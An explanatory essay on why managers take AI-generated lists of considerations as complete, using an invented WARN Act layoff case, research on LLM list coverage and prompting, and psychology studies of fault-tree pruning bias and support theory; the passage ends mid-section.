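# The illusion of completeness: why managers take AI-generated lists for exhaustive, and what reduces it

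## What does it mean to mistake an AI list for a complete one?

The illusion of completeness is the belief that a list covers more of the relevant factors than it does. It can arise when a manager asks an AI chatbot what to consider in a decision, receives a long and orderly list, and stops looking for anything else. Every item on the list may be true, and any harm comes from an omitted factor, which is a consideration that is material to the decision but absent from the list.

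Companies used software to help with decisions long before chatbots. In *Large language models present new questions for decision support*, Handler, Larsen and Hackathorn (2024) contrast older systems, which solved narrow problems in specific domains, with language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), which can help with many sorts of business decisions. They use Herbert Simon's framework, in which a person collects evidence, considers alternatives and then chooses. A list of things to consider belongs near the start of that process, so a gap in it can go unnoticed in all the later steps.

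### A layoff in two rounds

In an invented case, an American company with 150 full-time workers at one site lays off 30 of them in early March. Two months later orders are still weak, and the manager asks an AI system what to consider before laying off 25 more. The prompt describes the site, the 25 jobs and the weak orders, but not the March layoffs, which the manager regards as settled.

The answer covers severance, selection criteria, discrimination claims, morale, the handover of work and a dozen other things. It may even include an accurate description of federal notice law, which requires an employer to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff of 50 or more people. The manager is laying off only 25 people, so he or she ticks that item off and goes ahead the same week.

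The company may now have broken U.S. Congress' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, or WARN Act, which applies to businesses with 100 or more employees, not counting part-timers. The act is meant to give workers time to find another job or retrain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. A mass layoff occurs when at least 50 workers, making up at least 33% of the workforce at a single site, lose their jobs within 30 days. If 500 or more workers lose their jobs, the percentage doesn't matter. Thirty out of 150 is 20%, so the first round falls below both thresholds, as does the second.

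But the Act also covers employers who cut jobs in stages. If two or more groups of job losses at one site each fall below the minimum, the law adds them together when they occur within any 90-day period and their total exceeds the minimum. Cuts of 30 and 25 add up to 55 workers, or 36.7% of 150.

Under the Labor Department's rules, published as eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), the denominator is normally the headcount on the date when the first notice was due. The site had 150 workers on that date, 60 days before the March layoff, though only 120 remain by May. Under the same rules, employers should look 90 days ahead and 90 days back before they conclude that no notice is necessary, and each group laid off is entitled to the full 60 days' notice. The second round can therefore make the employer liable to the 30 people who left in March, when it is too late to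 warn them.

An employer that violates the Act owes each affected worker back pay and benefits for every day of the violation, up to 60 days, but never for more than half the days that person worked there. For 55 people, that is as much as 3,300 days of pay. Failing to notify the local government can add a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, which the employer avoids by paying the workers within three weeks of ordering the layoff. A court may reduce these amounts if the employer acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to believe it was following the law. The Labor Department doesn't enforce the Act, so workers, their representatives and local governments have to sue.

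The company can avoid the federal duty to give notice if it shows that the two rounds had separate and distinct causes and that it was not trying to evade the Act. That would be hard here, because weak orders led to both. It can give shorter notice if the second round follows from business circumstances that it could not reasonably have foreseen. People who retired or resigned don't count as losses. Nor do full-time workers whom the company had employed for fewer than six of the previous twelve months, because the Act classes them as part-time. If six of the 55 were recent hires, the total drops to 49 and the federal duty no longer applies.

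If the manager had given the 25 workers 60 days' notice in May, their jobs would have ended about 120 days after the first round, outside the 90-day window. (State laws can require more, and the federal rules don't override them.) The omitted factor was therefore easy to deal with if someone thought of it in time. Nearly all the facts that decide the question are about March or individual workers, and none of them were in the prompt.

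### How a language model produces a list

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, then selects one, appends it and repeats the calculation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, write out what this means for a list of items e₁ to eₖ:

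P(list) = P(stop | request, e₁ … eₖ) × P(e₁ | request) × P(e₂ | request, e₁) × … × P(eₖ | request, e₁ … eₖ₋₁)

The request appears in every term. The March layoff can affect the list only if the manager mentions it in the request or the system can find it elsewhere, such as in the company's files or an earlier conversation. The system can't learn from general knowledge of employment law that this company let 30 people go in March.

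Under the stopping term, the list ends when ending it is a likely enough continuation of the text. No step in the formula compares the list with the full set of things that belong on it. Chen and Fleming (2026) reach the same view in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, drawing on work on extracting safety-relevant components from technical documents. They argue that next-token prediction favours probable continuations over exhaustive ones, and that without a skeleton laid down in advance, the model has no principled way to test whether its list is finished. How much this affects completeness in practice has to be measured, and it varies with the task and the prompt.

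The AI system might still have been able to help. A model whose training data included the WARN Act can state the 90-day rule in general terms, or ask whether there were other recent layoffs at the site. Whether it does so depends partly on what its developers reward. *Rubricon* (2026) is a method for writing the rubrics that developers use to grade and train language models. Its instructions exclude caveats about facts the user did not describe from the list of missing items, but include legal considerations relevant to the question and exceptions implied by it. A grader could therefore plausibly count the 90-day rule as missing or not. This is one research method, and it is not evidence of what the large developers do. The exclusion is sensible enough, though, because an answer that covered every circumstance the user had not mentioned would be far too long to read.

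Two studies also provide some evidence on how models handle missing information. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested three models on questions where the evidence sometimes justified a firm "no" and sometimes left the matter open. With a plain prompt, all three erred more often by answering "no" when the evidence did not settle the question than by staying uncertain when it did. Explicit rules improved their accuracy but did not make them reliable at telling the two situations apart. In *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), a medical test, models had to apply clinical scoring systems to patients with some of the data missing. The prompt and the amount of data affected how often the models declined to answer, but the models did not accurately identify the cases with too little data to decide. Neither test involved business decisions, but the results make it risky for a manager to assume that the system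 will point out when a prompt lacks something important.

### Omission errors and commission errors

Most public discussion of AI mistakes concerns false statements, and the standard example is the invented citation. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied references to non-existent works on a large scale. A person who relies on such a reference makes a commission error, which means acting on something the AI stated wrongly. The manager in the layoff case makes an omission error, which means failing to notice or act on something because the AI did not mention it.

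Checking each item on a list against its source can reveal errors but not omissions. Willison (2025), in a post about AI hallucinations, quotes the correction note from a report at the centre of a news story about the Australian government. The publisher replaced the July version in September because there were errors in some citations and reference entries and in the summary of a court proceeding. Anyone could have found those errors by looking up the references one by one. In the layoff example, the manager could check every line against the statute, find them all correct, and still owe 55 people back pay because of what the list left out.

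*ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a guideline for reporting the use of language models in health economics research, draws a similar distinction between accuracy and comprehensiveness. It gives the example of a meta-analysis that describes all its included studies correctly but omits a pivotal trial. The guideline recommends comparing the output with an authoritative reference or having an expert look for what is missing. The comparison requires an existing reference, which is often available for a systematic review but not for one company's second round of layoffs.

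Chen and colleagues measured the asymmetry in AI reviewers, not people. They planted errors in answer keys and had language models review them. The models detected wrongly included entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. After a correction for false alarms on intact keys, the detection score was 0.30 for wrong inclusions and 0.09 for omissions, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can see a wrong entry and challenge it, but has to write the list again to find a missing one. This explanation seems likely to apply to human readers too. However, the tasks were word lists and programming tests, and the models mostly answered without reasoning first. Letting the model reason first closed the gap between judging entries and listing them when a short rule defined the whole set, but no such rule defines everything that matters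 to this layoff.

### A formula for the harm

Let coverage, c, be the share of the material factors that a list contains. Perceived completeness, p, is the coverage that the reader believes the list to have, and the illusion exists whenever p is greater than c. Finally, let s be the share of the missing factors that the manager later finds by other means, such as asking colleagues or thinking about it overnight. The list leaves out 1 − c, the manager recovers a share s of that, and so

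final coverage = c + (1 − c)s

Suppose that a decision has 50 material factors. The figures below are invented and serve only to show how the quantities interact.

| Case | c | s | Final coverage | Factors considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI list, no further search | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 35 of 50 |
| AI list, then further search | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 41 of 50 |
| Manager's own list, then further search | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 35 of 50 |

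The AI list covers ten more factors than the manager's own, but a manager who stops there ends up with exactly as many as an unaided manager would have. Slightly different numbers would change this result. If the AI list's coverage were only 0.6, the manager who trusted it would finish with fewer factors than one who never asked for it, and at 0.8 the manager would finish with more, despite the illusion. So the illusion alone doesn't show that managers would do better without AI lists.

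When the illusion leads a manager to stop searching, the share of relevant factors missed as a result is (1 − c)s, where c is the list's coverage and s is the share of the missing factors that the search would have found. In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or six factors. If the search would have found nothing, the loss is zero, however badly the manager misjudged the list. Perceived completeness matters because it determines how worthwhile further search appears. A manager who puts the list's coverage at 0.95 expects further search to add 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, or one factor, and may reasonably decide that this isn't worth an afternoon. That decision can be sensible given the manager's belief about coverage, even if the belief is wrong. A manager who knows the list is partial but stops because the deadline is tonight is not under the illusion.

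The formula makes two simplifications that matter. First, it counts all factors equally, while in the layoff case a single omission could outweigh most of the list. Weighting each factor by its importance fixes this without changing the formula's form. Second, and harder to fix, the table uses the same value of s with and without an AI list. The factors missing from a good list may be the obscure ones, and reading the list may itself change what comes to mind afterwards. If s fell from 0.4 to 0.1 as a result, the manager who searched after reading the AI list would end at 0.73 instead of 0.82.

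### Where the phrase comes from

The term "illusion of completeness", as applied to generative AI, comes from practitioners. Invivia uses it in an undated post for the "perceived accuracy or wholeness" of AI output that may not fit what the user needed. That sense is broad enough to cover images, posters and sales emails as well as lists, and it combines accuracy with coverage, which the layoff case shows to be separate things. The post offers examples and psychological explanations, but no data. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Problem with “Perfect” Answers* (2024), written for people in higher education, doesn't use the phrase but describes much the same behaviour, in which people stop searching because the answer they have looks perfect. Scholars do not seem to have settled on a definition. The narrower meaning, a belief about how much of the relevant ground a list covers, is useful because a researcher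 could test it by asking readers for p and comparing it with c.

The closest concept in the research literature is the "illusion of information adequacy", which Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) proposed in a paper of that name about disagreements between people. They gave 1,261 participants a hypothetical scenario. The control group read all the information and the treatment group read about half of it, yet the treatment group tended to assume that they had enough. The researchers attribute this to people rarely pausing to ask what they might be missing. That explanation fits the manager in May fairly well, but the participants were not managers making real decisions, and no AI system was involved. The researchers also withheld the missing half from the treatment group, whereas the manager already knew about the March layoff and only had to connect it with the list.

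## How much does an AI list leave out, and does a better prompt help?

To measure a list's coverage, a researcher needs a better list to compare it with. Nobody has one for most business decisions, but decision analysts, who help organisations work through hard choices, occasionally publish the full set of aims behind a decision. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (*Decision Analysis*, 2025), Simon and Siebert compared AI-generated lists with six of these published sets. No managers took part, but the decisions are organisational and the AI's task is close to the one in the layoff case.

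### Twelve lists and six expert analyses

The six decisions concerned the evacuation of large buildings, the appraisal of junior soldiers, energy in the US Department of Defense, cybersecurity planning, automated driving and the choice of early-stage drug projects. For each one, experienced analysts had worked out a set of objectives, which are things the decision-maker wants more or less of, such as safety or cost. A manager's list of considerations should also contain facts, risks and legal duties, so the study covers only part of such a list.

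The analysts used value-focused thinking, a method developed by Ralph Keeney. It separates fundamental objectives, which matter in their own right, from means objectives, which matter because of their effect on something else. For example, a self-driving car's response time matters because slow responses cause crashes, so it is a means objective and safety is the fundamental one. Counting both when comparing two designs would count the same benefit twice. A list of means objectives can also be long without covering much, since ten of them may serve the same fundamental objective.

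Simon and Siebert gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, two prompts per decision. The simple prompt was one sentence of the kind a layperson might type, plus a request to start each objective with "maximize" or "minimize". They described each decision in general terms to make the model less likely to draw on the published paper. The detailed prompt added an instruction to give only fundamental objectives and defined nine properties of a good set. One was completeness, meaning that the set includes every consideration that might reasonably affect the choice. They then rated all twelve lists on each property from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning they strongly agreed that the list had it.

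The model mostly wrote good individual objectives but poor sets of them. The lists' median scores were 6.25 for being understandable and 5 each for being controllable (the choice can affect the objective), measurable and operational (people can get the information they need to assess it). The medians were 2.75 for completeness and for being decomposable (each objective can be assessed separately), 3 for containing only essential objectives and for avoiding redundancy, and 2 for conciseness.

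| Decision | Completeness, simple prompt | Completeness, detailed prompt | Gaps that Simon and Siebert name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building evacuation | 1.5 | 1.5 | Risks to responders, impact on friends and relatives, property operations |
| Appraisal of soldiers | 2.5 | 3.5 | Motivation, resilience, confidence, self-esteem and work ethic (simple prompt) |
| Defence energy | 6 | 5.5 | Close to complete |
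| Cybersecurity | 1.5 | 3 | Only one catch-all objective for the impact of incidents (simple prompt) |
| Automated driving | 2 | 2 | Speed and comfort |
| Early-stage drug projects | 5 | 5 | Economic cost to society |

Anyone who worked from either evacuation list could compare plans in detail and never ask which plan puts firefighters in more danger.

Keeney reviewed those two evacuation lists, which were among the least complete in the study, and wrote, "Both lists are better than most individuals could create." He also said that neither should go into a proper decision analysis, because only fundamental objectives belong there. A list can fall far short of an expert analysis and still be longer and broader than anything the manager would have written alone. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that unaided people often miss up to half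 of the objectives that they later recognise as important.

Other decision analysts are more enthusiastic. Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek for criteria for buying an electric car in Slovenia for up to €35,000. They call the lists the most important single contribution of language models to this kind of analysis, and estimate that starting from one can save days or even weeks of work. But they judged the lists subjectively and had no reference list to compare them with. They tell users to check the criteria for relevance and correctness, which would not reveal a missing one. DeepSeek's list had eight headings but no crash-test rating. ChatGPT later proposed a structure for the same purchase that included one, along with life-cycle carbon emissions.

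### What the longer prompt changed

Asking the model for a complete list did little to make its lists more complete. Six decisions were each scored on nine properties, and the detailed prompt raised 15 of the 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point. It lowered six and left 33 unchanged. On completeness, two lists improved, one got slightly worse and three stayed the same. Simon and Siebert put the overall effect at 0.06 on Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference. They also found that the model largely did not follow the instruction to leave out means objectives.

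They then tried two techniques to improve the model's lists for two of the decisions, cybersecurity and drug projects. One was step-by-step guidance, along with nine devices that Keeney uses to help people state their objectives, such as writing a wish list for an ideal option. The other was critique and revision, in which they pointed out specific shortcomings of the model's list and asked for a new one. They took care not to give away the answer. For example, they might tell the model that two objectives overlapped, but not how to restate them.

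Used together, the two techniques reduced each list to six objectives. The redundancy score improved from 2 to 5 for cybersecurity and from 2.5 to 5 for drug projects, and most of the other weak properties improved too. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity but fell from 5 to 4.5 for drug projects. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), a press release from the association that publishes the journal, calls the combined result a significant improvement. That is a fair description of the lists' concision and structure. Cutting them to six items with so little effect on completeness is an achievement, but it tells a manager almost nothing about what the first list left out. The critique also came from experts in decision analysis, and Simon and Siebert say a layperson could not easily replicate it.

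### How far to trust the scores

All the scored lists came from one small model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Simon and Siebert ran some of the prompts through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and found broadly the same pattern, except that Gemini wrote shorter lists. They also tested three decisions from papers in other journals, with similar results. The general pattern is therefore more credible than the exact figures. They scored only one list per prompt, and a model can answer the same question differently the next time, so differences of half a point mean little.

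The researchers rated the AI lists themselves. Their separate ratings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.927, where 1 is perfect agreement, and at least one other author of each original paper checked the results. One of these authors said the objectives missing from the AI lists were relatively unimportant, so the researchers raised the completeness scores for that decision. Simon had co-written the defence energy paper and Siebert the one on drug projects. The AI lists scored highest for completeness on these two decisions, whereas raters protecting their own work would be expected to score them lower.

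A harder problem is that the experts' lists may also be incomplete. The AI lists for defence energy and cybersecurity both included scalability, which neither published set contained. Scalability may be only a means to something else, or the experts may have forgotten it, and we can't easily tell which by comparing the lists. A completeness score of 2.75 also can't be converted into coverage, because it measures how far two people agreed with a statement, not what fraction of the objectives they found. The scores show serious gaps in most of the lists, but not what percentage of the important objectives a typical AI list covers.

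### Why factors go missing

The prompt in the layoff case lacked a fact that no instruction to be thorough could have supplied. Simon and Siebert's lists seem to have been incomplete for a different reason, since the missing objectives were general and nobody needed inside information to think of them. Simon and Siebert suggest that these decisions are complex and uncommon, so the model's training text may cover them thinly. The exception was the defence energy decision, where the analysts had drawn their objectives from public documents that the model had probably also seen. If that explanation is right, an AI list should be most complete on subjects that people have written about at length, and least complete on whatever is peculiar to one company. But the explanation rests on a single decision, and they offer it only as a possibility.

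Eleven of the twelve lists had exactly 20 objectives, and the other had 15. Evacuating a building, appraising a soldier and planning cybersecurity are unlikely to all involve 20 objectives, so the model seems to default to that number. Many of the 20 were overlapping means objectives, and the list for building evacuation reached 20 without including the responders.

The user can also impose a limit. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a language model to extract the legal issues from court judgments, with a prompt that asked for the "one or two" main ones. More than 94% of the issues the model gave were correct, but it found only 70% of those marked by one human annotator and 82% of those marked by another. The researchers deliberately traded completeness for accuracy, and a manager who asks for "the top ten things to consider" makes the same trade, probably without noticing.

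Even when every relevant fact is in the prompt, a model may fail to combine them. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models readings from safety sensors. The models were nearly perfect when a single reading exceeded its limit. When several readings were high but each was below its own limit, none of the models gave a precautionary warning in the scenarios tested. Putting the data in a table instead of prose did not consistently help, and one model did significantly better with prose. This is a single-author preprint about older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and the task is very different from management. Still, the two rounds of layoffs have the same structure, since each is below the threshold but the total is above it.

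### Newer models on hazards and legal issues

Omissions are easier to measure in safety engineering than in most of business, because engineers write down what an analysis should contain. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on hazard analyses from the car industry. Each case described a car that accelerates when it shouldn't, along with the manoeuvre, road, weather, speeds and other traffic. The models had to describe the hazard and identify who was at risk, and another AI model compared their answers with those of certified engineers.

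With worked examples in the prompt, all nine models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for covering the people at risk. But the best score was 0.20 for tracing how the malfunction leads to a hazardous event in the particular scenario. Wu and colleagues identify omitting critical context as one of the main failures, although the prompt contained that context. So coverage can be nearly complete for a standard category, such as who might get hurt, but poor for the details that distinguish one situation from another.

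Wu and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Coverage of the people at risk fell for seven of the nine models, in one case from 0.97 to 0.68. The models also became more likely to dismiss real hazards. Among cases that the engineers had rated as needing a formal safety level, the share that the models put in the category below all of those levels rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. These results show that a more elaborate prompt can make omissions worse, but the cases all involve one type of malfunction, so we can't assume that the same would happen with a list of business considerations.

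The choice of model can greatly affect how much a list leaves out. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports that when models from five vendors applied the same hazard-analysis method to hardware systems, their thoroughness varied more than threefold. A manager who sees only one model's answer cannot tell where in that range it falls.

Some results seem reassuring but come from checking only the items on a list, which can't reveal missing risks. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), people rated 78% of the unsafe actions that a model listed for a car's brake-hold function as correct and useful. For *LITMUS* (2026), a system that compiles risks from the scientific literature, experts checked whether the listed risks were consistent with the intended use and whether the supporting text was relevant.

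Some evidence suggests that AI lists can be thorough. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), raters judged the legal issues that several models found in a consumer's complaint against a hotel and considered Claude 3's coverage thorough. This result comes from one scenario, written in a structured legal format that left the model little to discover. Real clients and managers rarely present their problems that way.

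### Systems that ask questions first

If missing facts are a large part of the problem, the AI system could ask for them before it answers. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this, using 461 Chinese and US court cases turned into simulated clients who each know only their own version of events. A model could send the client up to ten questions or messages before writing a legal memo. Legal experts listed the questions a good lawyer would ask and the points the memo should address, and a panel of AI judges did the scoring.

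GPT-5.5 ranked first of 26 models, covering 84% of the facts, meeting 58% of the experts' requirements for questions and addressing 54% of the legal points. Claude Opus 4.7, in fifth place, scored 73%, 36% and 35%. Few of the claims in GPT-5.5's memos lacked support in the conversation (it scored 0.93 out of 1 on this measure), but it still missed nearly half of the legal points. The models did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to elaborate. The manager who doesn't mention the March layoffs because they seem settled is a little like one of these clients.

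*PLawBench* (2026) points to a similar weakness. In 183 low-scoring legal consultations, models often failed to ask about the evidence needed to corroborate key facts. Neither result means that asking questions is useless. *DLawBench* shows how good the questions are but not how much they help, because it doesn't test the same model answering without asking anything.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) come closer to that second question, using business decisions, in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*. They wrote 30 scenarios, ten each at the strategic, tactical and operational level, and planted three ambiguities in each. They distinguish four types of ambiguity: missing context, vague definitions, contradictory information and unclear language. In one scenario, a company must achieve "broad market adoption" of an AI companion, with no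 definition of "broad". Its founding principles conflict with its investor's demands, and a forthcoming summit may change the rules.

Four models had to identify the ambiguities. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.956 of them right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.922, GPT-5.1 0.878 and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat 0.833. But the prompt defined all four types, gave examples of each and told the models to name exactly three, and even picking three at random would score 0.75 on average. By the same arithmetic, Gemini named the right three in 26 of the 30 scenarios and DeepSeek in only 15. The test also can't show whether a model would notice ambiguities unprompted, which is what the manager in the layoff case needed.

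Ozturk Birim and colleagues then had three management academics answer Gemini's clarifying questions, used the answers to rewrite the tasks, and asked Gemini for a decision on each version. Claude graded the decisions from 1 to 5. The score for respecting the task's constraints rose from 3.15 with all three ambiguities left in to 4.53 with all of them resolved. Part of that gain may be automatic, because the clarified task states constraints that Gemini previously had to infer. But the grades for justification quality and for agreement with the recommendation also improved, so clarification probably does help.

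There was no detectable difference in how actionable the decisions seemed, whether they were based on guesses or on answers. Grades for actionability were near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. Sixteen practising managers who rated ten of the decisions also gave very high marks for actionability.

None of this measured coverage directly. The academics could also settle matters that a real manager couldn't, such as the outcome of the summit. And a model that is good at finding ambiguities may not mention an obvious flaw. When the researchers defined "broad market adoption" of a product meant to relieve global loneliness as 100 users in the first month, three of the four models accepted the definition and Claude objected. This was a single scenario, so it is weak evidence of which model is better in general.

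### Categories, roles and repeated lists

Many prompting guides recommend giving the AI a structure to fill in. Sirch (2026) notes in a master's dissertation on managers' use of language models that there is little empirical evidence on how prompt design affects the way a problem is structured. The advice is plausible given Chen and Fleming's argument that a model needs a structure to tell whether its list is finished.

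Hazard analysis is a good example of how a fixed structure can guide a model's list. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) considers what would happen if each action in a system were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. It finds language models effective at exploring problems this way, but reports no measure of coverage. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* goes further by using a program to create a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of failure, each of which the model, Claude Opus 4.8, must address. In one analysis, the model filled all 156 slots.

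This guarantees completeness only within the grid. If somebody leaves a controller out of the description, the program creates no slots for it, and the result looks just as complete. A manager could ask for legal, financial and personal consequences before, during and after the layoff and get nine full boxes with nothing about March in them. A line for "other job cuts at this site in the past 90 days" would solve the problem, but only someone who already knew the rule would think to add it.

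A structured prompt can also do worse than a plain one. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of getting decision criteria from a model, including a prompt that followed the analytic hierarchy process, a formal method for breaking a decision into weighted criteria. An AI judge picked the output that best matched the criteria people had used. For GPT-4o mini, the plain prompt won in 40 of 75 cases and the structured one in 13. The researchers suggest that the plain answers were broader and that models struggle to follow several steps of instructions at once. The models tested were older and mostly small, and newer ones may well handle structured prompts better.

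Another option is to have the model answer in several roles. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) proposes AI agents that each take a technical, organisational, financial or legal point of view, list the risks independently and then merge their lists. This could well counteract the tendency to list commonly discussed items, since a model in the role of an employment lawyer seems more likely to include the 90-day rule. It would still have no information about March unless somebody mentioned it.

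The same goes for asking the question several times. Suppose that a factor has a chance q of appearing on any one list and that the lists are independent. The chance that at least one of k lists includes it is then

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 0.3, five lists raise the chance that at least one mentions the factor to 0.83. With q at 0.01, they raise it to only 0.05. Repeating the prompt is therefore an easy way to find factors that the model mentions some of the time, but it is nearly useless for those that depend on a fact the model doesn't have. Lists from one model are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real gain will usually be smaller.

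Asking "what is missing?" is a less demanding version of Simon and Siebert's critique and revision. Used on its own, their method raised completeness from 3 to 3.5 in one case and lowered it from 5 to 4.5 in the other. Chen and colleagues also found that AI reviewers barely noticed missing entries in answer keys. Asking the question takes almost no effort and may well turn up something useful, but a reply of "nothing important" is weak evidence that the list is complete.

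### Merging a human list with an AI list

Simon and Siebert don't expect prompts to solve the problem, and they worry that decision-makers will accept the first output as sufficient. They recommend a procedure in four steps:

1. People brainstorm their own objectives before they see any AI output, so that it doesn't anchor them. The AI then produces a separate list from a detailed prompt.
2. Someone who understands both lists merges them by hand. For each objective that appears on only one list, he or she decides whether it is essential and new.
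3. The AI improves the individual objectives, for instance by making them clearer or easier to measure. People group similar objectives and remove overlaps.
4. The people responsible check the whole set against the decision and go back to an earlier step if something is wrong.

Based on the scores, the AI works on the properties where it did well, and people handle the set as a whole. Organisational decisions will probably need a decision analyst for some of this, but Simon and Siebert think the procedure can help with smaller personal decisions without one.

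They demonstrate it on defence energy, with a human list of nine objectives and an AI list of twelve. Six objectives appeared on both. They also kept one that was only on the human list (energy consumption) and two that were only on the AI list (security against hostile interference and the logistical burden of supply), then merged and pruned the result to six. They made up the human list for the purpose, so the example shows how the steps work but doesn't test whether people who follow them do better.

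The second step improves coverage the most, because each list can supply objectives that the other left out. If a manager's list covers half of the material factors and the AI's covers 70%, and the two miss things independently, the merged list covers 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 85%. In practice, people and models probably miss some of the same obscure factors, which would lower that figure.

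## Why does a partial list look complete?

Merging two lists by hand takes time, so a manager will only do it if the AI's list seems likely to have gaps. Nobody seems to have measured how complete AI lists look to managers, but psychologists have studied a closely related judgement since the 1970s, using a diagram of the reasons a car won't start.

### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to sort the things that could go wrong with a complex system into categories, or branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when part of the tree is missing. Their full tree for a car that fails to start had six specific main branches (the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems".

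In one version of the experiment, experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that won't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. One group saw the full tree, and another saw it with three branches removed.

Taking branches off a diagram doesn't change what goes wrong with cars, so the missing causes should be counted under "all other problems". Suppose, to invent some figures, that the first group puts 40 of the 100 cases under the three branches the second group can't see, and 10 under "all other problems". The second group should then put 50 under "all other problems". If they put 10 there, they haven't noticed the gap at all, and if they put 20, they have made a quarter of the necessary adjustment. The test works even if nobody knows how often batteries fail, because it only compares the two groups' estimates.

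Fischhoff and colleagues found that both college students and mechanics were quite insensitive to what was missing. Mechanics know that ignition systems fail, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

The number of cases people put under "all other problems" roughly measures 1 − p, where p is perceived completeness. Someone who puts 20 of 100 cases there believes that the named branches cover the other 80. The measure is only approximate because the estimate weights each cause by how often it occurs. The tree also reminded people that other problems existed, and they had to estimate how many cases those problems caused. An AI list rarely comes with such a reminder or a request for an estimate, so a manager may never make one. That could make the illusion worse, but it could also mean that many managers have no definite belief about coverage until somebody asks them.

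Later experiments suggest that knowledge of the subject helps only partly. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people with more knowledge were more accurate and less biased than people with less, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) reports that knowledge of the subject also reduces a related bias, though even top experts in decision analysis were susceptible to it. If these results carry over to AI lists, a general manager would be worse than an employment lawyer at sensing that the layoff list is partial, even though the manager is more likely to need the list.

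### Why people underrate "all other problems"

Psychologists call this error "pruning bias" and disagree about its cause. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility.

Availability means that people don't think of the missing causes because nothing on the diagram brings them to mind. Reading the listed causes may also make the others harder to recall, an effect called part-list cueing. With ambiguity, people do think of a missing cause but count it under one of the remaining branches. Someone who sees no ignition branch might put a worn spark plug under "other engine problems". Credibility matters because people who assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything common will conclude that the missing causes are rare.

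To tell these explanations apart, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed people coming up with causes of the fault.

In the layoff case, the three explanations would describe different managers. One reads the list and never thinks of March. Another sees an entry for "compliance with notice law" and takes it to include any rule about earlier layoffs. A third wonders about March but reasons that an AI system that knows so much employment law would have mentioned it if it mattered. Only the third manager's mistake comes from trusting the AI system. The second sees no gap in the list because a broad heading seems to cover earlier layoffs. So to the extent that ambiguity explains the fault-tree results, people forgot less than their estimates suggest.

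*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* argues that explanations of this kind can't fully account for the way that people's estimates depend on the categories they see. It proposes that people begin by giving every category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know about the differences. One way to write this is

judged share of "anything else" = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × b

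where n is the number of categories including "anything else", b is the share that the person would give after proper thought, and w is the weight left on the equal split. Suppose that b is 0.3 and w is 0.5. A list with five headings and a line for anything else has six categories, so the judged share is 0.5 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.23. If the same content appears as 20 bullets, there are 21 categories and the judged share falls to about 0.17. The list has become no more complete, but the part outside it looks smaller.

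In the original experiment, removing three of the tree's seven branches raised each branch's share under an equal split from 1/7 to 1/4. Someone who never noticed the gap might therefore raise the estimate for "all other problems" a little, so a small rise doesn't prove that people partly noticed what was missing.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general account. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, give the formula for the judged probability that a hypothesis H is true rather than an alternative A:

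P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s(H) is the support for H, the combined strength of the representative examples of H that a person has in mind at the time. Spelling out what a description includes, which the theory calls unpacking, can raise support by adding examples or making them more vivid, even though the event is the same. For example, people judge death from "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" to be more likely than death from "homicide" when the alternative in both cases is accidental death.

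An AI list unpacks one side of a comparison into specific items. Let A be the hypothesis that the layoff's most serious problem is on the list, and H the hypothesis that it is not. The support values in this table are invented.

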